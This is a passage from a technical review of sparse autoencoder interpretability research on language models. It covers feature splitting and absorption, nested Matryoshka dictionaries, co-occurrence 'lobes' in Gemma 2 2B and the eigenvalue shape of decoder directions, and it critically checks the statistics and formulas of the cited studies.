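Pairs of unrelated features pass easily. When a feature for "red" is inactive, a feature for "square" is sometimes inactive too, which gives −1, and sometimes active at many times its average, which gives a large positive number, so the range covers every possible cosine. But a feature for "labrador" is never active when a feature for "dog" is inactive, so the only value in the range is −1. That pair passes only if the cosine is 1, which would make the two directions identical.

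The reason is the same as in Chanin and colleagues' proof. "Dog" is active whenever "labrador" is, and its activation can decrease, so moving some of the "dog" direction into the "labrador" feature lowers the sparsity penalty.

A dictionary can avoid the problem by replacing "dog" with a feature for each breed, which is ordinary splitting, or by keeping a "dog" feature that is inactive on labradors, which is absorption. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the new categories is "all the other dogs". In both cases, the features are no longer active together. An SAE can therefore split a hierarchy that the language model represents well, so the split is not evidence that the model lacks the general concept.

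Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. All of the about 14 million pairs of features passed on English Wikipedia and on the kind of web text used for training. Some pairs failed on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a feature for French loan words is rarely active in English, but it was active throughout French text, including whenever a feature for words like "as" was active.

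The failures show that the test can detect a mismatch between an SAE and its data, but passing it is weak evidence for the theory. The condition depends on the whole range of activations, so a pair usually passes if the specific feature is active without the general one on even one token.

The theory also predicts that, with enough features, the best dictionary has only one active feature per input. Two active features that contribute the vectors v and w add ‖v‖ + ‖w‖ to the sparsity penalty, while a single feature pointing along v + w adds ‖v + w‖, which is never more. The dictionary needs one feature for each ray, meaning each direction from the learned offset in which inputs lie, though it can ignore inputs very close to the offset. The color example has nine rays. Real activation vectors rarely lie on exactly the same ray, so splitting could produce far more features than the model has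 concepts.

### When the pieces come from a curve

Dorrell's theory predicts endless feature splitting on a curve, because every point can lie on its own ray. But in Michaud and colleagues' experiments, splitting stopped early when the points varied in distance from the center.

The ordinary SAE encoder may explain the difference, because it has to activate each feature by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. Suppose a feature's encoder weights point toward the middle of its arc, and the feature is active there at a distance of 0.5 from the center. At a distance of 2, it will also be active on points about 75 degrees to either side, since cos 75° is roughly 0.5/2. A single threshold therefore can't select a narrow arc at both distances, but Dorrell's ideal encoder can.

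In Michaud and colleagues' model, two exponents determine how far fine splitting crowds out rare concepts. The frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a concept with n features falls as n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the width N of the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide would find only about five times as many concepts. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on spheres of six to eight dimensions when every point was the same distance from the center. They don't know the value of α or β for real activations.

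Their results make it unlikely that curves explain splitting in general, because activations on real curves vary in strength. Curves still fit particular cases, such as the weekday features and Claude's character-counting features, where there is evidence besides the features being close together.

### Atoms and molecules

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of "atomic" directions, with only a few present on each input. They call a feature that mixes several atoms a "molecule". They prove that wider dictionaries recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common, as long as the SAE allows the right number of active features.

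Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With only one feature for all three, an SAE learns the "pet" direction with a little of "dog" and "cat" mixed in. Dorrell's theory gives the same result, because an optimal dictionary has to mix the direction of a breed without its own feature into the "dog" feature. With two features, the SAE learns "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", so no feature is active on all pets. With three, it can learn each atom separately, so it again has a general "pet" feature.

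This would explain the letter "a" feature that narrowed and later became general again. In the dictionary of 2,048 features, the direction for words starting with "ab" was roughly 0.85 of an "ab" atom plus 0.36 of an "a" atom. But Peng and colleagues used features from their largest dictionary as stand-ins for the atoms, so the decomposition can't show that those features are indivisible.

They also tested predictions that don't depend on such stand-ins. SAEs trained on different collections of text should share features for concepts common in both. Between 26% and 59% of features had a match with cosine similarity of at least 0.7, compared with at most 15% for PCA directions. Large dictionaries should also contain both general and specific features. For word prefixes, places and biological species, average detection at every level was best in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features. The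 largest dictionary for one model had 114,762 pairs in which one feature appeared to be a special case of another. Some of these pairs formed a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

This seems to contradict Dorrell's conclusion that an optimal dictionary can't contain a hierarchy, but the two theories use different sparsity rules. Dorrell's L1 penalty increases with total activation, so weakening the general feature always helps. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active features and apply no penalty below that limit, so turning off the general feature helps only when the limit is tight. *A is for Absorption* also reports absorption in SAEs with this kind of limit. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that SAEs mix correlated features when they have too few or too many active features, and concludes that most SAEs in use have too few.

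When an SAE is trained with a limit on the number of active features, the angle between two features on a map may be partly arbitrary. Peng and colleagues show that if "dog" is always present when "labrador" is, the SAE can subtract any amount λ of the "dog" direction from the "labrador" feature and compensate by activating "dog" more strongly. The reconstruction and the tokens on which each feature is active stay the same, so the loss does too. But if the two directions are perpendicular and of equal length, the cosine between the features is 0 at λ = 0 and −0.71 at λ = 1.

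Peng and colleagues predict that clusters of related features should spread out once a dictionary has enough features and allows enough of them to be active. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture implies that the features should stay close. For features that detect prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.008 in one of 131,072.

This favors Peng and colleagues' theory for spelling features, but the larger dictionary also allowed 128 active features per text instead of 64, so its size may not have been the cause. They suggest that the features around the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude are molecules sharing a San Francisco atom, and that the penalty used in training was too high. They didn't test Claude's features, so this is a prediction.

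### What nested dictionaries change

*Matryoshka* SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the training objective so that general features have to stay general. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* divides one dictionary into nested parts, so that the first m₁ features form the smallest, the first m₂ form the next, and so on. Each part has to reconstruct the activations without help from later features. Apart from a term that keeps features from dying, the loss is

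Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features.

Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest part and "short" comes later. If the general feature does not activate on "short", the smallest part loses the S direction and its error rises, because the "short" feature isn't available to replace it. This added error can outweigh the benefit of having one fewer active feature, so nesting can keep the general feature active. It does not have this effect if both features first appear in the same part.

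The paper reports a test of this on artificial data with a known tree of general and specific directions. An ordinary SAE learned general features that did not activate when their more specific child features were active, and the parent and child features had high cosine similarity. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with little overlap.

The problem also occurred in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had a feature for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature did not activate on "Lily", which had its own feature.

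On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and lower cosine similarity between nearest neighbors than ordinary SAEs, but slightly worse reconstruction. Because both kinds of SAE were trained on the same model, this is the best evidence from a real language model that the training objective affects how close features are on a map.

The comparison doesn't show which arrangement is closer to the model's own. An objective that requires general features might produce some that the model doesn't use. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels. Peng and colleagues think ordinary SAEs may not need nesting if they are large enough and allow enough active features.

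### Telling the explanations apart

Absorption is the best explanation for "short" and "Lily", where a general feature has a gap that a specific feature fills. Combination fits the many features for "the", and it fits features with several unrelated parents better than the other explanations. The third base64 feature tracks a real difference between strings, but it could be either a true feature of the model or a combination of "base64" and "contains ordinary text".

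One test is whether the differences between features match. If "the in mathematics" and "the in physics" are combinations, subtracting one from the other should leave the difference between mathematics and physics. The same subtraction with features for "of" should give the same result, so the four features should form a parallelogram. Li and colleagues searched for such parallelograms in Gemma 2 2B and found mostly noise, but their method had weaknesses, so this is only slight evidence against combined features being common there.

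Researchers could also remove a suspected part from a feature, as Chanin and colleagues did with the S direction, and see which of the feature's effects disappear. If "the in physics" is a combination, removing the direction for "the" should leave a direction that still makes physics words more likely. If the features lie on a curve, they should have a natural order, and moving the activation to a point between two of them should produce an effect between theirs.

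A third test keeps the width fixed and lets more features be active at once. Combined and absorbed features should then tend to separate into their parts, as the letter "a" example suggests, while directions that are close in the model itself should stay close. Retraining the largest Claude dictionary with a lighter sparsity penalty would show whether the eleven San Francisco features also move apart.

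## Whether features that fire together lie together

In the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues, two features ended up close only because their directions occurred together. Li and colleagues report that features that are active together also tend to lie close together across a whole dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the dictionary into a few large groups of features that tend to be active in the same stretches of text, such as one group for code and mathematics. They argue that each group also has its own part of activation space, and call the groups lobes, by loose analogy with the brain. Their study is the main evidence that a feature map has large regions as well as small clumps.

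Decoder cosine does not measure whether two features are active on the same tokens, as Droste and colleagues point out, so joint activity has to be measured separately.

### Counting joint activity

Li and colleagues used the Gemma Scope SAE for the layer 12 residual stream, which has 16,384 features, an average of 41 of them active per token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public collection of text that includes code, scientific papers, chat logs and parliamentary proceedings. They took up to 1,024 tokens from each document and split them into blocks of 256, for a total of at most 200,000 blocks. A feature counted as active in a block if its activation exceeded 1, and two features co-occurred if both were active in the same block.

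With blocks, features can count as related when they share a subject but not a token, as the base64 features for letters and digits do. But one block can contain up to about 10,500 activations (256 × 41), so features for common words co-occur with nearly every other feature, and a raw count of shared blocks would mostly show which features are common.

The phi coefficient corrects for this. Suppose features A and B are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks and share 40 of them.

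| | B active | B inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| A inactive | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If a, b, c and d are the four inner cells, read row by row, then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

In this example, phi is (40 × 840 − 60 × 60) / 90,000, or 0.33. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 1 if the features are active in exactly the same blocks, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they are active together less often than chance would predict.

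Li and colleagues also tried four other measures. The table compares all five on the pair above and on two pairs of unrelated features that share only as many blocks as expected by chance.

| Measure | Formula | Related pair (100 blocks each, 40 shared) | Unrelated pair (100 each, 10 shared) | Unrelated common pair (500 each, 250 shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | As above | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard | a / (a + b + c) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
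| Dice | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Overlap | a / (blocks of the rarer feature) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Simple matching | (a + d) / (all blocks) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Only phi is zero for both unrelated pairs. Jaccard, Dice and overlap score the two common but unrelated features higher than the related pair. Simple matching hardly separates the related pair from the unrelated one, because it counts every block where neither feature is active as agreement.

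### From pair scores to lobes

To turn these scores into lobes, Li and colleagues used spectral clustering, which needs only a table of affinities between pairs. It treats each feature as a node in a network and the affinity Aᵢⱼ as the strength of the link between features i and j. It then gives each feature a number xᵢ so that strongly linked features get similar numbers, which means making

Σ Aᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

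as small as possible, under a constraint that stops all the numbers from being equal. The solutions are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the affinities. For k groups, the algorithm computes k of these eigenvectors, which gives each feature k coordinates, and K-means then sorts the features into k clusters by those coordinates.

Suppose there are four features. A and B have an affinity of 1, as do C and D, and every other pair has an affinity of 0.1. The sum is 1.6 if A and B get the number 1 and C and D get −1, but 8.8 if A and C get 1 and B and D get −1. The first sum is smaller, so the algorithm separates A and B from C and D.

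The user chooses k, and the usual form of the constraint favors groups with similar total affinity, so the roughly even two-way split of the dictionary doesn't mean that half of Gemma's features concern code. Spectral clustering also normally assumes that no affinity is negative. Phi can be negative, and Li and colleagues do not describe how they handled pairs with negative values.

### What the lobes contain

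With two lobes, one was more active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the code and mathematics lobe stayed mostly intact, and the English lobe split in two, with one part for short texts and dialogue, such as chat and parliamentary proceedings, and the other for scientific papers. All five measures produced a code and mathematics lobe, so this group does not depend on the choice of phi.

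The lobes' names come from a further run on 10,000 documents. For each block, Li and colleagues recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features active. They then used the Pile's source labels to count how often each lobe ranked first in each type of document. The size of the lead doesn't affect the count, so a block with 6% of one lobe's features active and 5% of another's counts as much as one with 20% and 1%.

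Lobes match document types partly because of how the lobes are formed and named. Features share a lobe because they are active in the same documents, and the lobe is named after those documents. The names are a fair summary of what the groups are about, but they contain no information about decoder directions.

### Two tests of position

Li and colleagues tested the link with geometry in two ways, both in the full space rather than on a flat map. In one test, they ran spectral clustering again with decoder cosines as the affinities and compared the resulting clusters with the lobes. They scored the match by adjusted mutual information (AMI):

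AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's cluster reduces uncertainty about its lobe. E is the mutual information expected by chance, and H is the average entropy of the two groupings, which is the most mutual information they could have. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

In the other test, they trained a logistic regression to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. This classifier multiplies each of the direction's 2,304 coordinates by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained it on 80% of the features and tested it on the rest. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each lobe, so a classifier that always picks the larger of two lobes gets only 50%.

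For comparison, Li and colleagues shuffled the cosine-based cluster labels among the features and recomputed the AMI many times. The real AMI was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled scores. For the classifier, they replaced the decoder directions with random unit vectors, and the real accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the accuracies for random directions. They conclude that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke".

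### Significance and strength

The scores are less striking than the standard deviations. Li and colleagues plot them without printing exact values, but the AMI corresponding to 954 standard deviations is only about 0.06 to 0.08. The balanced accuracy is about 0.8 to 0.9. Random directions score about 0.5 on this measure, which indicates that the comparison used two lobes.

If both groupings split the dictionary in half, an AMI of 0.07 means they agree on about 65% of the features, compared with 50% by chance. Clustering the decoder directions without looking at any text would therefore recover the lobes poorly. Finer groupings did not match closely either, as the AMI stayed below 0.3 for all five measures when the number of clusters rose from roughly ten to a thousand.

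The number of standard deviations is so large because the dictionary is large. For two equal halves of 16,384 features, shuffling the labels typically changes the AMI by only about 0.00006, so 954 standard deviations correspond to an AMI of about 0.06. This chance variation is inversely proportional to the number of features, so the same weak match in a dictionary of about a million features would be about 61,000 standard deviations above chance. The number of standard deviations is excellent evidence that the match is not a coincidence, but it doesn't measure how close the match is.

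The two tests measure different things, so an accuracy above 80% can't be compared directly with an AMI of 0.07. The cosine-based clustering splits the features in whatever way best fits their directions, which may not be the division between code and prose. The classifier is given the lobe labels and can search all 2,304 dimensions for any axis that separates them.

A classifier can separate the lobes with high accuracy using a small difference along one axis. Each coordinate of a random direction in this space has a standard deviation of about 0.02. Suppose the code features are shifted by 0.02 along one axis, all other features are shifted by 0.02 the opposite way, and nothing else distinguishes them. A classifier using this axis would be right 84% of the time. But the average cosine would be 0.02², or 0.0004, between two features in the same lobe and −0.0004 between features in different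 lobes, so both kinds of pairs would be nearly perpendicular on average.

The real lobes may differ along many axes and by more than this. The average cosines within and between lobes would show how far apart they are, but Li and colleagues do not report them. Their t-SNE plots can't establish that distance, because t-SNE mostly preserves near neighbors. The lobes look well separated in the plots, but many small families, each belonging entirely to one lobe, could produce the same patches of color.

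### What the comparisons leave open

Shuffled labels and random directions are both baselines in which joint activity is unrelated to position. Li and colleagues convincingly rule out that possibility. But random directions also lack a real dictionary's tight groups of related features and uneven spread across axes, so a real dictionary could beat them without having any large regions.

One simpler cause is how often features are active. Phi tends to group features of similar frequency. For example, if a feature is active in 10 of 1,000 blocks and all 10 are among the 500 blocks of a common feature, phi is only 0.10, whereas two features that are each active in 10 blocks and share just 5 have a phi of 0.49. Frequency is also related to direction. In a less sparse SAE for the same layer, Li and colleagues found that the rarest third of the features lie more along the axes on which Gemma's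 activations vary most. Frequency probably isn't the whole explanation, since it wouldn't by itself sort features into code and prose. Shuffling the labels only among features of similar frequency would show how much frequency contributes.

Shared tokens are a more serious concern. Features that respond to the same token, such as the many for "the", often have similar directions, and some of them will also be active in the same documents. If features are split at random into training and test sets, a test feature will often have close relatives in the training set, and the classifier can assign it to their lobe. Accuracy would then be well above 50% even if these families of features were scattered at random through the space. Keeping each family entirely within one set would prevent this. Another check would be to rerun both tests after giving each family its own random rotation, which preserves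 the angles within the family but destroys any larger arrangement.

The mix of documents could also create lobes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 blocks are code, and two features are each active in 20% of the code blocks and 1% of the others. Even if the features are independent within each kind of text, both are active in about 12 blocks, compared with 4.5 expected by chance, and their phi is 0.12. Any two features that are more common in code would be linked like this, even if one detects semicolons and the other detects the word "license". A collection without code would have no such links and presumably no code lobe.

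This alone would explain the groups but not their link with direction. Both could arise if Gemma adds a shared component to its activations throughout a code document, in effect marking the text as code. Features learned mostly from code could then each include a little of that component, as in the example with a single shifted axis. The lobes would still reflect something in the model, but only one direction rather than a region with its own internal organization. A researcher could test this by removing the average difference between code and prose activations from every decoder direction and retraining the classifier. They could also compute phi within code documents only and check whether the features that remain linked are still close.

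### Joint activity by neighbor rank

Li and colleagues also made a simpler measurement that doesn't use clusters. For each feature, they found the k-th nearest neighbor by decoder cosine similarity and computed phi for the pair. They did this for several values of k and compared the results with phi for randomly chosen pairs. Closer neighbors had higher phi, and the pattern was clearer at layer 12 than at layer 0.

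The difference between layers makes sense because features in the earliest layers mostly reflect single tokens, and similar tokens don't have to occur in the same document. "Northern" and "southern" may often appear together, but two spellings of one word usually won't. By layer 12, the model has had more layers in which to combine each token with its context, so features can be close because they concern the same subject.

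This is good evidence for a local link, and the choice of k in a clustering algorithm can't have produced it. It doesn't establish that lobes exist, because the result would be the same if the features formed thousands of small families with no larger order among them. A lobe that contains half of the dictionary has about 8,000 features. If it is a single region rather than a collection of small families, phi should stay above the level for random pairs even for neighbors ranked in the thousands.

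Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms. It may come from Gemma itself, if overlap between correlated features helps the model as it helped Prieto and colleagues' small network. Or it could be partly a product of the SAE's dictionary, if features were absorbed or combined during SAE training.

There is also a reason to expect features that are never active together to share a subspace. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that a model can save space by using the same dimensions for subjects that almost never occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, and telling them apart by context. The results by neighbor rank suggest that this is not the main pattern at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, but it could still hold for some pairs of features.

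### Lobes or cuts through a continuum

The lobes may have no real borders. Suppose features ranged evenly from pure code, through technical writing, to casual conversation. Spectral clustering would still return two lobes if it were set to find two, with the cut somewhere in technical writing. A classifier could then predict which side of the cut a feature was on.

The three-lobe result is slight evidence against this simplest kind of continuum. If features were spread evenly along a line, going from two groups to three would replace the cut in the middle with cuts at one third and two thirds. But in Gemma, the border of the code and mathematics lobe mostly stayed where it was. That border may be more distinct than the one between dialogue and scientific papers, though a continuum with more than one dimension could produce the same result.

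The eigenvalues from spectral clustering would better test whether the features form separate groups or a continuum. If there were exactly two groups with no links between them, two eigenvalues would be zero, with a clear gap before the next. In a continuum, the eigenvalues would rise gradually. Li and colleagues chose the numbers of lobes for their plots by hand and do not report such a gap.

Other work on joint activity has found very different numbers of groups. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) kept only the 1% of feature pairs with the highest normalized mutual information, then ran the Leiden algorithm, which finds densely linked communities without requiring their number in advance. Removing communities of fewer than four features left 814. This does not contradict the count of two or three, because the models and SAEs differ. The 814 would probably change with a different cutoff or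 minimum size.

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) chose the number of groups more systematically for its atlas of features, which it built from their activations on whole sentences. It considered the quality of the groups' descriptions, how much those descriptions repeated one another, and the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in data without structure. These criteria are sensible for an atlas that people will read, but a number of groups that gives clear descriptions is not necessarily the number of separate groups in the model.

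### Evidence from other models

No known study repeats the two lobe tests on another language model, layer or SAE. A summary from a research institute that several members of Li's team belong to lists as an open question whether the structure holds across model families and scales. The evidence for the lobes therefore comes from one SAE on one layer of a small model, although the comparison by neighbor rank also covers layer 0.

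Fernandez-Boullon and Magarinos-Docampo (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, represented each feature of a GPT-2 Small SAE as a network of the tokens that often appear near its strong activations, linking tokens that occur close together. Clustering these networks produced groups for code-like templates, for languages and scripts, and for heavy punctuation. Clustering the features by decoder cosine similarity did not recover those groups. This fits the low AMI in Gemma, but the study compared the kinds of text that features respond to, not whether they are active in the same blocks. It was also a proof of concept on a small synthetic set of texts.

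O'Neill and colleagues came closest to a negative result when they searched for clusters of decoder directions in their SAEs for scientific abstracts. They reordered the decoder matrix to put similar features next to one another and looked for blocks along its diagonal. Gao and colleagues had earlier found two clusters with this method, but O'Neill and colleagues found no meaningful ones. A search for visible blocks could easily miss a difference as slight as the one a classifier can use. Each of their SAEs also covered only one field. If the lobes in Gemma come mainly from the contrast between code and prose, similar lobes would be unlikely to appear in an SAE for astronomy abstracts.

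Repeating the tests would be fairly easy, because Li and colleagues published their code and Gemma Scope includes SAEs for every layer. The most informative version would use a different mix of documents and put each family of similar features entirely in either the training set or the test set.

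## The shape of the whole cloud of features

Sorting features into lobes requires choosing how many groups to look for. Researchers can avoid that choice by measuring how far the whole cloud of decoder directions spreads along each axis of the activation space. Li and colleagues found that the cloud in Gemma 2 2B is wider along some axes than others, most of all in the middle layers, and they compare it to a "fractal cucumber". The evidence for this uneven shape is good, but a cloud can be uneven without having any regions. Li and colleagues also tried to measure how strongly the features cluster, but that measurement has problems.

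### Eigenvalues and widths

The shape comes from the covariance matrix of the directions:

C = (1/N) Σ (dⱼ − m)(dⱼ − m)ᵀ

Here N is the number of features, dⱼ is the decoder direction of feature j, and m is the average direction. The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular axes, ordered from most to least variance. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the directions along its axis, so its square root measures the cloud's width there. A perfectly round cloud has equal eigenvalues.

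Every decoder direction has length one, so if m is close to zero, the 2,304 eigenvalues for Gemma 2 2B add up to about 1. Multiplying each eigenvalue by 2,304 brings their average to about 1, which makes them easier to compare.

A finite set of random directions never forms a perfectly round cloud. The smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries have only about seven features per dimension, so some axes get more than their share by luck. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory, gives the range of the scaled eigenvalues for N random directions in d dimensions:

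(1 − √(d/N))² to (1 + √(d/N))²

For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, √(d/N) is 0.375, so the eigenvalues range from 0.39 to 1.89. The largest can therefore be almost five times the smallest even if the directions have no structure. For a dictionary of about a million features, the range narrows to 0.91–1.10.

### The slopes in Gemma 2 2B

Many spectra of eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, which *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) defines as

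λⱼ ∝ j^−α

where λⱼ is the j-th largest eigenvalue. On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −α. Li and colleagues fitted such a line to the 100 largest eigenvalues at each layer. They left out the others because the smallest ones drop off abruptly, which they attribute to the limited number of points. The table translates their slopes into the fall from the first axis to the hundredth, and compares them with approximate values for random directions.

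| Directions | Slope | Hundredth eigenvalue as a share of the first | Hundredth width as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | −0.24 | 33% | 58% |
| Layer 12 | −0.47 | 11% | 34% |
| Layer 24 | −0.25 | 32% | 56% |
| Random | About −0.03 | 90% | 95% |

All three layers are far from the random case, so chance can't explain the shape. But the slope gives only the ratios between eigenvalues, not the share of the total variance that these axes hold. Suppose the hundredth scaled eigenvalue at layer 12 is 1.7, as it would be for random directions. The first would then be about 15, and the top 100 axes would hold 13% of the variance, compared with 8% for random directions. The difference is equivalent to about 900 of the 16,384 features lying entirely within those axes. In this example, the cloud is much longer along a few axes, but most of its variance lies along the others.

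Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar fall in three TopK SAEs they trained on the second layer of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs had about 16,000 to 65,000 features. Their slopes ranged from −0.54 to −0.72 and were shallower for wider dictionaries. These slopes are steeper than the layer 12 slope above, even though they come from an early layer.

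The two sets of slopes may not be comparable. Peter and Søgaard don't mention leaving out the smallest eigenvalues, which drop abruptly and make a fitted line steeper. If they used all 2,304 eigenvalues, even random directions would give a slope of roughly −0.33 for 16,384 features and −0.17 for 65,536. The slopes they report are much steeper than these, but much of the difference between their dictionaries could come from the number of features alone.

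The conclusion that a small number of directions capture most of the variance is too strong. If a power law with the reported slopes held across all the axes, capturing half of the variance would take about 270 to 530 axes, compared with about 800 for random directions.

### Possible sources of the uneven shape

An SAE reconstructs activations that vary more along some axes than others, so its decoder directions might point more toward the axes with the most variance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs with fixed random decoder directions on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one type of SAE, random directions spread equally over all axes explained 43% of the variance in the activations, while random directions drawn with the activations' covariance explained 57%. Matching the directions to the activations' covariance can therefore improve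 reconstruction even when the directions aren't learned.

However, Li and colleagues report that the eigenvalues of the activations fall much more slowly than those of the features. If the features only reflected the spread of the activations, both sets of eigenvalues would fall at the same rate. The two studies are compatible if the activation eigenvalues stay fairly level over the first hundred axes and then fall.

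Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may act as a bottleneck and compress information into fewer axes. The flatter activations also count against this suggestion, because a bottleneck in the model should be visible in its activations as well as in the SAE's dictionary.

Differences in how often features are active could explain why the dictionary is more uneven. If the features were active independently, the covariance of the reconstructed activations would be

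Σ vⱼ dⱼdⱼᵀ

where vⱼ is the variance of feature j's activation. A rare feature has a small vⱼ, so it adds little to this sum, but the dictionary's covariance gives every feature the same weight. A thousand rare features crowded along a few axes would stretch the dictionary while hardly affecting the activations.

The tendency of the rarest third of the features in one layer 12 SAE to lie along the activations' main axes is some evidence of such crowding. To measure it, Li and colleagues gave each feature the score

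(1/n) Σ i (pᵢ · dⱼ)²

where pᵢ is the i-th of the n principal axes of the activations. A direction spread evenly over all the axes scores about 0.5, and one along the first axis scores close to 0. The rarest third contains about 5,500 features, more than enough to supply the 900 in the example above. Removing it and recomputing the slope would be a quick test.

Frequency can also affect the shape less directly. In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that differences in how often features are active gradually deformed the regular figures, until the features abruptly changed to a different arrangement. Peter and Søgaard found that feature frequencies also roughly follow a power law, with slopes of −1.00 to −1.20. But uneven frequencies don't have to produce an uneven cloud, because random directions could have the same frequencies and still form a round one.

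Dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, are a less likely source. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives good evidence that they come from Gemma rather than from SAE training. The study removed the subspace spanned by the dense features at layer 25 from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense features than one trained after removing an equal number of other features. Decoder directions might well align with an axis that Gemma uses on most tokens.

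But there are too few dense features to stretch the cloud much. Layer 25 has 21 dense features that promote or suppress next tokens with a particular first letter. These make up 20% of its dense features, so the layer has about 105 in total. Even if all 105 lay within the top 100 axes, they would account for only about an eighth of the 900 in the example. Many of them also form opposite pairs, and each pair lies along its own line, adding only about 0.3 to that line's scaled eigenvalue.

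The share of dense features in the dictionary doesn't match the slope's pattern across layers either. It is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers, while the slope is steep at layer 12 and shallow at layer 24. Dense features also rarely follow the activations' main axes. One pair of opposite features reconstructs most of the first principal axis, but the other dense features lie mostly outside the space spanned by the first five.

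Training SAEs on activations with the same variance along every axis would directly test the activations' role. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) come close to this in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*. They whiten the activations, which means rotating them onto their principal axes and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. In tests that included layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, whitening made single features about 7% more accurate at detecting known concepts but slightly worsened reconstruction.

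If a dictionary trained this way were round in the whitened space, the spread of the activations would probably be causing the uneven shape. But Sarawatula and Klindt undo the whitening before they compute the reconstruction error, so errors along the widest axes still add the most to the total. A cleaner test would compute the error in the whitened space too.

### An uneven cloud without regions

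Li and colleagues tested their cloud against an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud that thins out smoothly from its center. Rejecting this null model shows only that the cloud isn't round, because the test would also reject an elongated cloud with no gaps or clumps.

A cloud can have many clusters and equal eigenvalues. If 16,384 features formed 2,304 tight clusters of about seven, each along a different perpendicular axis, the scaled eigenvalues would all be close to 1.

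The work of Prieto and colleagues provides a more realistic example. They note that the best linear network for compressing data into m dimensions keeps the m axes along which the data vary most. If the columns of W are the feature vectors, WᵀW is then a projection onto those axes. It follows that WWᵀ is the identity matrix, so the feature vectors have the same total squared length along each of the m dimensions, even when correlated features point in similar directions. (Rescaling the vectors to length one can change this.)

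The lobes could also have little effect on the eigenvalues. A shift of 0.02 along one axis would be enough for a classifier to separate code features from the others, but it would raise only one scaled eigenvalue, from about 1 to about 2, barely above the random range.

The uneven shape probably doesn't explain the tight groups of related features either. With the first scaled eigenvalue at 15, as in the example above, the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions would rise only from 0.021 to about 0.024, and the typical nearest-neighbor cosine from 0.08 or 0.09 to about 0.1. But Michaud and colleagues found nearest-neighbor cosines well above the random level at the same layer.

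### The clustering entropy

To measure clustering separately from shape, Li and colleagues estimated the entropy of the cloud along its 100 widest axes. Entropy is high when points are spread out and low when they are concentrated. The estimate uses the distance rᵢ from each point to its k-th nearest neighbor. A ball with this radius contains about k of the n points, so the density near point i is roughly k/(n V rᵢ^d), where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the density, which gives

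H ≈ (d/n) Σ log rᵢ + log V + log(n − 1) − ψ(k)

where ψ(k) is a correction close to log k. Clusters bring neighbors closer together and lower H.

A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance. Li and colleagues therefore define clustering entropy as the entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariance as the cloud, minus the cloud's entropy H. It should be zero for a Gaussian cloud and higher for a more clustered one.

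Their formula for the Gaussian's entropy contains an error. The standard formula is

(d/2)(1 + log 2π) + ½ Σ log λᵢ

but both the preprint and the journal version leave out the ½. One dimension is enough to show that it belongs there. Doubling a distribution's width must raise its entropy by log 2, but it multiplies the variance λ by four. Half of log 4 is log 2, so the formula without the ½ counts the change twice.

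The error would be large if Li and colleagues used the printed formula in their calculations. For the example spectrum at layer 12, the formula makes the Gaussian's entropy about 340 too low, so a Gaussian cloud would have a clustering entropy of about −340 instead of 0. The size of the error is half the sum of the log eigenvalues, which varies between layers, so it could create or hide differences between them. Their printed formula for H also omits the log V term, which is about −91 in 100 dimensions, but this affects every layer equally.

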